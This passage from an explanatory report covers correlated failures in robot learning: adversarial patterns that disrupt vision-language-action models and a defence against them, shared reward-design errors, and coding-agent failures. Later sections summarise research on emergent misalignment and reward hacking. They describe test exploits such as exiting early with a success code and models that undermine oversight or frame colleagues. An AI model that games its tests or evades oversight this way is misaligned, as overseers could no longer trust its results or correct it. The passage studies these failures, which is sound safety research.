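| OpenVLA | Second arm | 4% | 60% |
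| π0 | Normal scene | 92% | 92% |
| π0 | Pattern made with the method of Fu and colleagues | 21% | 89% |
| π0 | Second arm | 45% | 83% |

A real robot arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts under normal conditions. It succeeded in 5 of 20 with a pattern in view, and in 16 of 20 when the defence was also used. The defence detected the pattern in all 20 disrupted attempts.

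The second arm is the clearest example of why the independent measurement helps. Wang and colleagues compared their detector with five that use only the image, measuring how often each scored a disrupted image higher than a normal one. Guessing would be right half the time. With a second arm in view, the image-only detectors were right between 48% and 78% of the time, because a realistic arm doesn't look suspicious, while the new detector was right at least 95% of the time. Its advantage over the best of the others was much smaller for printed patterns, and on π0 one image-only detector did slightly better.

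A second sensor isn't enough by itself. π0 already receives joint readings as an input, yet the patterns still disrupted it. The defence works because it explicitly compares the two sources, which the model had apparently not learned to do.

The detector could also miss a pattern that made the robot misjudge a cup without affecting how it saw its own arm. An intruder who controlled the robot's firmware, as on the Unitree robots, might be able to falsify the joint readings too. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked, and found that patterns that evaded it lost most of their effect. But they tried this with only one kind of attack, on OpenVLA and one group of tasks.

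The defence needs no retraining, so a maker could add the same check to every model fine-tuned from a checkpoint. But if the stored camera position were wrong, the check would give wrong results in every task.

### Failures without an attacker

Ordinary changes can also cause failures, and they are more common in households than patterns designed to confuse a robot. LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 benchmark that alters LIBERO's scenes in controlled ways, found that success rates could fall from about 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's position or the arm's starting pose. A model trained from one camera position may link a place in the image directly to a movement. If someone then knocks the camera, a cup appears in a different place in the image and the arm reaches for the wrong spot.

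A knocked camera can cause errors in every task on a robot, even if no two tasks share a model, because they all use the same camera. The joint check might detect the problem, since the arm would no longer appear where it should, given the stored camera position. The robot would then need to recalibrate the camera rather than hide parts of the image. Wang and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus to vary only lighting and backgrounds, and their detector still worked well under those changes.

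Before introducing the ball, Yang and colleagues ran 13 simulated tasks on a clean table and again with random lighting, different materials and irrelevant objects. Average success fell from about 60% to 33% for RDT and from 77% to 36% for π0. For π0, these changes lowered success about as much as the ball did on a clean table.

A second arm, like the one in the defence tests, could also come into a robot's view by accident. Two robots might work at one bench, or a household robot might see its own arm reflected in an oven door. Unlike a printed picture, a reflection would move with the real arm, which might make it either more or less confusing than a picture. None of these studies tested reflections.

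No published test appears to have directly measured whether models built from the same checkpoint fail under the same changes, which is the most important question for amortized misspecification. Average success rates can't answer it.

The results from Yang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of RDT and π0, two models from different families. Across the 13 tasks, the correlation between the two models' drops in success rate when the table became cluttered was only about 0.12. Success at placing a burger and fries, for example, fell from 78% to 6% with π0 but only from 52% to 25% with RDT. This suggests that clutter doesn't hurt the two models most on the same tasks, though 13 tasks are too few to be confident. The same calculation for two descendants of OpenVLA would show whether a shared ancestor makes the drops more alike.

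A better test would put both models in identical scenes and record which attempts each one fails. The changes would have to be fairly small, to keep failure rates low. If each model fails 70% of the time, both would fail in 49% of scenes by chance, and they could both fail in at most 70%, so the homogenization ratio can't exceed 1.43. If each fails 10% of the time, the ratio can reach 10, which would make a shared weakness much easier to distinguish from chance.

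## Are separately designed rewards wrong in different ways?

A robot maker that distrusts a shared checkpoint or sensor could put more of the specification into separate rewards, one for each task. This spreads the risk only if the rewards contain different mistakes. Twenty penalties that copy the same 140-newton figure all repeat the same mistake, but designers who each work out a reward from scratch might make different ones.

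### Combining several rewards for one task

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) makes the most direct case for separate rewards, though for one task in several environments rather than several tasks. Usually, a designer tunes a single reward until the robot behaves well in every test environment. This can take many attempts, because a change that improves the robot's behavior in one environment may worsen it in another. Ratner and colleagues instead let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and they then infer a common goal from all of these rewards.

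The method relies on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which argues that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and should consider where the designer expected the reward to be used. If the designer of a self-driving car thought only about dry roads, the reward is weak evidence of how fast the car should go in the rain.

Let $\theta$ be a possible true reward, and let $\tilde\theta_i$ be the reward the designer wrote for environment $M_i$. The robot's belief in $\theta$ after seeing all $N$ written rewards is

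$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_N) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$$

Each factor in the product is larger if the written reward leads to good behaviour according to $\theta$:

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) \propto e^{\beta R(\xi_i;\,\theta)}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the path the robot takes in environment $i$ when it follows the written reward, $R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is the value of that path if $\theta$ is the true reward, and $\beta$ is how reliably the designer chooses good rewards.

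Suppose the designer of a drinks-carrying robot may want it to avoid only vases, only people, both or neither, and the robot starts by assigning these four possibilities equal probability. One room contains a vase but no person, and the designer writes a reward that sends the arm around the vase. Another contains a person but no vase, and the reward there sends the arm around the person. If designers get this kind of choice right 90% of the time, a designer who wants the robot to avoid both would write these two rewards with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability is 0.09 if the designer wants it to avoid only vases, 0.09 if only people and 0.01 if neither. The robot is now 81% confident that it should avoid both, even though neither room contained both.

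Ratner and colleagues tested the method in two user studies. In one, 30 people used sliders to set the value of different terrains in a grid world. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time than designing a single reward, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments it led to 69.8% less regret, which is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward. The improvement remained when the researchers applied similar inference to the single reward, so the inference alone didn't cause it.

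In further tests, separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The advantage mostly disappeared when all five were present, because the designer had to weigh them all at once anyway.

These studies show that separate design can be easier, but they don't test whether the errors are independent. Each participant wrote all of the separate rewards, so a single misunderstanding could affect every one. The researchers also showed participants the path the robot should take and gave them the list of features, so nobody could aim for the wrong behaviour or forget a feature. Those are probably the errors that separate designers are most likely to share.

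### What correlated errors do

Multiplying the factors assumes that, given the true goal, errors in the different rewards are independent. If they aren't, the robot counts the same evidence several times. Three independent rewards that each favour a conclusion by 9 to 1 together favour it by 729 to 1. If the designer wrote one reward and copied it twice, the odds should still be 9 to 1.

Correlation also limits averaging, as it did with the three language models' forecasts. Suppose $n$ designers each estimate how heavily a robot should penalise spills. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average combines $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ with $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $n^2$, which gives

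$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If their errors are independent, 20 designers reduce the variance to 5% of $\sigma^2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 20 designers reduce it only to 33.5%, and no number of designers can bring it below 30%, which is only slightly lower than the variance with three independent designers.

Averaging also can't restore a feature that every designer forgets. If none of them thinks about the temperature of the tea, each implicitly gives it a weight of zero, so its average weight is zero too. Their agreement may even make the result look reliable. The Bayesian method can't restore temperature either if it isn't among the features, as in the earlier model of the tea drinker's preferences. If temperature is among the features but no test environment contained hot tea, the robot remains uncertain about it, and a cautious planner can take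 that uncertainty into account.

Correlation still affects how 20 different household tasks fail, even though nobody would average their rewards. In the earlier example, each task had a 1% chance of failing. A correlation of 0.3 between failures would raise the variance of the number of failures from 0.198 to 1.33, which is 30% of the way to the variance for a single shared limit.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

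In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues looked for common errors in 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of these closely, often by writing to the researchers, and developed eight sanity checks. The table shows the checks with clear counts. The totals vary because some rewards didn't allow the calculation and some researchers didn't describe how they had worked.

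| Problem | Publications with the problem |
|---|---|
| The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring only outcomes | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| The reward favours driving over staying parked even at a drunk teenager's crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
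| The publication omits part of the problem specification | 9 of 10 |

The other three checks are for loopholes, missing outcomes such as passenger comfort, and outcomes counted twice in the reward. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because the designers had noticed and removed any during trial and error.

Under a simple reward, a car can score higher by crashing than by staying parked. Suppose it earns one point for each 1% of the trip it completes and loses 10 points for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 50 − 10 = 40, while staying parked scores 0.

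A larger penalty reverses the order, but it may still accept far too many crashes. To check this, Knox and colleagues calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked would score just as well. If $p$ is the probability of completing the trip, the two are equal when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where each $G$ is the total reward for that outcome. With a penalty of 200, a completed trip scores 100 and a crash scores −150, so $p$ is 0.6. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked even if nearly 40% of trips end in a crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long, that is one crash every 20 kilometres. To demand at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be 1,000,000 points.

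Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. This real-world standard doesn't apply to one of the nine, which was for a racing video game.

The designers had a common reason to keep the crash penalty low. A learner crashes often at first, and a large penalty can teach it to stay parked before it has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers who never raise it will all err in the same direction, even if they work independently.

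Other faults had a common cause but different effects. They came from reward shaping, which means giving extra reward for behaviour that should help a system learn. One team penalised changing lanes, another rewarded overtaking, and another encouraged the car to always steer straight. A car penalised for changing lanes may stay too close to an unpredictable pedestrian, while one rewarded for overtaking may overtake when it should wait. These rewards are less likely to fail in the same situation than rewards that share the same low crash penalty.

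The counts alone don't prove that the errors are correlated. If every team independently had a 95% chance of setting the crash penalty too low, all nine would do so 63% of the time. But if a company trained nine cars with these rewards, all nine would have the same fault, whether or not the designers had influenced one another.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from these manual checks, and describes looking for every unintended incentive by hand as impractical. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes searching for test environments that are likely to expose errors in a reward. One useful environment, a fairly empty road with two human-driven cars, looked easy but led the autonomous car to crash. In simulations, this search produced better rewards than choosing environments at random or by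 apparent difficulty. However, the designers were also simulated, and a program that already knew the true reward corrected the mistakes. Real designers who share a misconception might draw the wrong lesson from the same crash.

### How experts arrive at the same mistake

Driving researchers can read one another's papers, so they may have copied some of their common errors. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning as each designed a reward in a separate session.

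The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

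Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour under the best possible policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues traced most of these errors to the same habit of rating how good it was to be in each state. Of the 30 participants, 83% did this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

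A rough calculation shows why. At the water, the agent is usually hungry but not thirsty, which earns 0.3 points per step. It loses 1 point on each thirsty step, and there is about one of these for every ten others, so it averages (10 × 0.3 − 1)/11, or about 0.18 points per step. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns about 2.7 points on the way there and 10 for eating until thirst returns, then loses about 9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Most trips do worse, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food.

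If 20 experts with this habit each designed a reward for a different household task, they could easily all make the same error, even if their rewards had no numbers in common. For example, a laundry robot rewarded for holding a shirt neatly might never put it down.

Participants also tended to fit their rewards to a particular way of learning. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that performed much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them had tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm, but submitted a reward that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

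In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent performed while training on each. When they changed the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one. With one reward, the agent averaged about 12,600 points at a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,300 at 0.8.

This kind of overfitting could give separately designed rewards a common weakness. Suppose the household robot's designers tune 20 rewards to the same learning algorithm, and the company later replaces that algorithm. Several of the rewards might stop working at once, even though none of them had changed. The experiment covered one simple domain, so it isn't clear how often this would happen with real robots.

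Designers can also fail together simply because some situations are harder than others. Let $d$ be the chance that a randomly chosen designer's reward fails in a given situation. Two designers who work separately both fail there with probability $d^2$. Across all situations, the average is

$$E[d^2] = (E[d])^2 + \text{Var}(d)$$

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every situation is equally hard, so joint failures are more common than that.

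Booth and colleagues reported a failure rate of 17% in the easy layout and 53% in the hard one. If the two layouts were equally common, a typical reward would fail 35% of the time, and two rewards that failed independently would fail together 12.3% of the time. Because failures concentrate in the hard layout, both would instead fail 15.6% of the time, a correlation of about 0.15. Shared habits and copied numbers could raise the correlation further.

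### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Nobody seems to have measured joint failures among separately designed rewards on a large scale, but researchers have done so for computer programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. This improves reliability most when the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment was the best-known test of this assumption. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that 27 programmers at two universities, working without communication, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.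 A few types of fault, mostly in particular geometric calculations, accounted for most of these joint failures.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of programmers. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the trial tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs.

To find out whether the failures were independent, they counted the inputs on which at least two programs failed. If program $i$ fails on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, independence gives an expected count of

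$$10^6\left(1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i}(1-p_j)\right)$$

The product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. The expected count was 115.36, but the actual count was 429.

Most of the faults were in two of the 15 conditions that the program had to check. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

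Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle error seems to come from difficulty rather than ambiguity, since the correct answer is clear once someone thinks about the geometry. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, which affected results when the angle was very close to a threshold.

### How much a vote helps

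Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387.44 of the million inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on 130.99. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 68% had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

This improvement is less impressive than it looks. One program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting almost eliminated the errors peculiar to that program because its two partners usually outvoted it. The published totals also fit closely if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. In that case, a randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared fault, and a group of three has a 31% chance that at least two members contain it, so voting gives little protection against that fault.

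If more than half of the versions share a fault, a majority vote is more likely to reproduce it than one version picked at random. Seven of the nine driving rewards scored a crash above staying parked, so a randomly chosen reward has a 78% chance of this fault. If three of the nine are chosen at random, the chance that at least two have it is 92%.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of programs. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. After removing programs that failed basic tests, they compared pairs in which both programs had some failures. On average, 65.9% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input,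 the figure was 71.8%.

Some of this overlap probably occurs because some tests are harder than others, whereas the chance figure assumes that every test is equally likely to cause a failure. Separating edge cases from ordinary ones removes only part of that effect. But for someone who relies on a vote, it matters little whether programs fail together because of a shared habit or a hard test.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much voting improved reliability. The average program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, a reliability of 0.88. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Independent failures would therefore have allowed a reliability of roughly 0.95.

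Groups of three programs from different models achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 27% for groups from one model. Varying the prompt made little difference, with 44% for mixed prompts and 41% for the same prompt. No pairing of models was more reliable than the best single model, which reached 0.98.

The researchers read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different could have the same cause. One problem required programs to work out how values were connected on a grid. Thirty-four partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of using totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of the layout. Counting joint failures can therefore miss some shared faults. The 12 models didn't include the largest available in 2026, and newer ones might make fewer of these errors or different ones.

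The comparison with programs could be too pessimistic, because all the programs in a vote are written to solve the same problem, while folding laundry and loading a dishwasher have little in common. Rewards for these two tasks can share errors only in what both must cover, such as force on a hand or damage to objects. The comparison could also be too optimistic, because the programs had a precise specification and a reference solution that could reveal errors. Designers of household rewards usually have neither, so a mistake common to all 20 rewards could go unnoticed for longer.

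### When one language model writes every reward

Reward designers can also have a language model write the rewards. In Eureka, a system introduced in 2024, a model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several rewards. The system trains a robot controller with each one, keeps the reward whose controller does best and asks the model to improve it. In one run on a button-pressing task, the best of the first eight rewards led to success 89% of the time, while the worst never led to success.

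Many similar systems followed, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks. One model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward. Most of the systems performed about equally well, which suggests that how a system organises its search matters less than one might expect.

The study also measured how far the written rewards were from each benchmark's own reward, which the model wasn't shown. The distance is 0 if two rewards lead to the same best behaviour and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. On ten manipulation tasks, rewards from three systems averaged about 0.2. Two rewards that are each 0.2 from a third can be at most 0.4 apart, so different systems must often have written fairly similar rewards for the same task. They may have found the right answer, the model may have seen the public benchmarks in training, or it may approach such tasks in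 a consistent way. The researchers didn't test other reward-writing models, so the results can't separate these explanations.

Later versions of the rewards were no closer to the benchmark's own. Most written rewards are weighted sums, and the researchers suspect that revisions mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure. If so, a term missing from the first version will often stay missing.

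A high score also didn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the benchmark's main reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is over ten times the force ISO/TS 15066 allows on a hand, even in a brief impact. The policy scored poorly on a separate measure based on human preferences.

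Sometimes the fault was in the benchmark's human-written score, not in what the language model wrote. On two walking and crawling tasks, all nine learned policies that scored above 75% moved unnaturally, according to the two researchers who rated them. The researchers then wrote simple controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. A system that uses such a score to choose between rewards will favour the same odd behaviour whichever model writes the rewards.

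If Claude Opus 5 wrote the household robot's 20 rewards, they would be separate files by a single designer. The results on programs suggest that rewording the request would add little independence. Using several different models would add more, but the rewards would still be less independent than the separate files make them seem. Having a single designer can also make a shared flaw easier to fix. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, adds an instruction asking for safe, stable and smooth motion. Similarly, a company that found a missing force penalty could add one sentence to the shared prompt and generate all 20 rewards again, which would correct them all if the model followed the instruction in every task.

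### When one model scores every task

Some systems also use a model to judge the results. RDA, one of the six in the comparison, gives video frames of the robot to a vision-language model, which judges how well the robot completed each part of the task. In the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 both wrote the rewards and did this judging. If it treated force as unimportant when writing a reward, it may not check for excessive force when judging the result.

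The video itself also lacks some information. On manipulation tasks such as pressing a button, human ratings of success correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78. On tasks helping a patient, the correlation was only 0.36, because people can't easily see how hard a robot is pressing. The researchers expect models to have the same difficulty. Their model judge also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and only a human noticed the problem.

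A general reward model would go further and score behaviour directly in any task, so nobody would have to write separate reward code. Its weights would then be a shared design, like the gripper. If the model failed to recognise an infant's fist as a hand, it could give a high score to crushing the fist in all 20 tasks.

Buying reward models from two companies might not help if both companies started from the same pretrained model. Reward models learn partly from people's choices between two behaviours. Suppose the pretrained model associates fast movement with competence, and neither company collected examples in which people preferred a slower robot. The earlier fine-tuning experiments suggest that this bias could survive in both reward models, since nothing in the new data contradicts it. Both would then reward a robot for rushing while it helps a disabled owner out of bed. A robot maker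 would need to know which pretrained model each company used and which comparisons it collected before treating the two reward models as independent.

Force is easier to check, because a sensor in the gripper can measure it directly. A rule that lowers the score whenever the reading passes a limit would catch the 3,000-newton error without relying on either model, but someone would still have to choose the right limit for an infant.

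## A reward error in one task that changes behaviour in others

When one network is trained on twenty tasks, an error in one task's reward can cause a failure common to several of them, even if no other reward contains that error. Training on a reward changes the network's weights, and the other tasks use many of the same weights. For example, an error in the laundry reward can change how a robot handles its owner when helping her out of bed, even if the reward for that task is perfect.

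### How an update for one task reaches another

The linear model that explained why biases survive fine-tuning also shows how an error spreads. Each training step adds a multiple of the example's features, $x$, to the weights. If training on that example raises its output by $a$, the output for another input $x'$ rises by

$$a\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{x \cdot x}$$

Suppose the robot sets its pulling force as a weighted sum of three features: whether it is holding cloth, whether it is holding a person, and whether something resists. A shirt caught in the washing machine has the features (1, 0, 1), and an owner who needs a pull to get up has (0, 1, 1). A faulty laundry reward is based only on speed, and training on it raises the pull on the shirt by 20 newtons. Half of the increase comes from the weight for cloth and half from the weight for resistance, so the robot also pulls its owner 10 newtons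 harder.

Training on both tasks at once would correct this, because the weights can fit both, but fine-tuning on laundry alone would not. In a large network, pretraining largely determines which features two tasks share, so whether an error spreads depends on the prior.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known evidence comes from language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security hole that the answer didn't mention. One answer copied a file and then let every user of the computer alter it.

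The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The team then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored or what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to these. The fine-tuned model did so 20% of the time, for instance by praising Nazi ideology or suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

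The 20% figure overstates how often this happens in general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team had picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, so insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply.

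Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested this control in *Conditional misalignment*. They put the same questions inside a note that resembled the training requests and mentioned class materials and legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on the requested insecure code then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. An innocent explanation in the training data seems to weaken the effect without always removing it.

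### From a faulty grader to exploited tests

These models learned from written examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested a wrong reward directly. The researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers in one area, such as health, law or car maintenance. For many of these areas, the model also became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to produce through training, perhaps because the model already contains something like it.

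A grader that pays for bad advice is deliberately perverse. A test that a program can pass by cheating is a more ordinary reward error, and Anthropic studied the consequences of one in November 2025. Its researchers, MacDiarmid and colleagues, used coding tasks from the company's own production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the procedure, which they reproduced at the UK AI Security Institute:

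1. The model learned about possible exploits, either from hints in its prompt or from invented documents added to its training text.
2. It wrote programs for coding tasks, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that passed the tests.
3. The researchers tested the resulting model on situations outside those tasks.

One exploit exited the program with a success code before the tests could run. Another returned an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. Exploiting a reward in this way is called reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine human oversight.

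Anthropic tried several remedies, and Dubiński and colleagues give figures for two. Ordinary safety training, based on human feedback about chat-like conversations, reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out a task with tools. A household robot's work is closer to the agentic tests.

The other remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that the exploit was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat on the tests, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the exploit were unchanged, so this is good evidence that the spread of misalignment depends on how the model interprets the exploit.

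### Building the remedy into the prior

Developers have to add an inoculation prompt to every later training run. Putting the same message into the shared model once would take less work. Jose and Stastny tried this by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. They then gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

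The documents appeared to work, since the model described reward hacking favourably even when questioners argued against it. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. Inoculation prompts kept the score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

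The documents alone raised misalignment on one test, so some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning. Even so, the documents clearly didn't protect the model. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat adopted those views.

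General training in good character may not prevent the original error either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that such training did not stop the model gpt-oss-20b from learning to exploit coding tests.

### A character already in the model

The leading explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on insecure code could teach the model a narrow habit, or it could strengthen a malicious character that would write such code. Strengthening that character would affect the model's answers to every question.

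Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the features before and after fine-tuning on bad data. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 most promising and raised each one in the original model. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers, and they called the most effective one the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which shows that the feature affects misalignment and isn't just correlated with it.

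Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four open models, which gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time when steered in the same way. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the responsible features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a model that had received no safety training, so it can't be only a side effect of that training.

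Experiments that change no weights also support this. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful financial or sports advice into a model's prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions 32% to 34% of the time when the examples appeared as earlier answers by the assistant, but about 1% of the time when the same text appeared as documents. Eight examples could hardly have created a new character, so they probably brought out one that the model already had.

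It is less clear how specific the mechanism is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is consistent with the tasks already being linked before fine-tuning, but the link doesn't have to be a character. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately fine-tuned models can show similar directions of activity without using the same components.

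### Overtraining and measurement errors

Schreiber and Goldstein instead attribute the problem to training for too long. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and counted a model as affected only if it became significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o was affected, but only 2 of the 12 open models were affected in both training runs. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion parameters.

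In the affected runs, the models had learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided significant misalignment while keeping 93% of the task learning on average. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite from a smaller model, whose insecure coding kept improving after misalignment began.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since one is about when the change happens and the other is about what changes. Early stopping may also hide the problem, as the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version under hostile prompts. Early stopping may not help with reward hacking either, because misalignment rose together with the rate of cheating in Jose and Stastny's experiment.

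Some of the measured effect may not be misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that measuring misalignment with a single rate can confuse a loss of ability with a change in behaviour, and that two models with similar rates may misbehave in quite different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Differences in answer length accounted for most of the almost immediate repair that a few good examples seemed to produce in a misaligned model.

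Results for reward hacking are also uneven. Wang and colleagues studied real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, all of which learned to exploit the tests when given hints, but misalignment varied widely. Their worst run without hints used a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned about the exploits from documents. It averaged 12.8% over six tests of misalignment, mostly because it scored about 65% on whether it would frame a human colleague for its own benefit. The other five tests averaged about 2%. Golechha and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompts, whereas Anthropic did, as did Jose and Stastny.

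The effect occurs in some models, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones. Even *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which favours the character explanation, accepts that the effect is far less universal than the first study suggested.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

A low rate on ordinary questions can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4o after training it on bad data that was either mixed with good data or followed by it. They asked each question in its ordinary form and again with a cue from the bad data.

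| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Chat data with 20% insecure code | A request to answer in a code template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | A request to answer in a code template | Near 0% | 0.41% |

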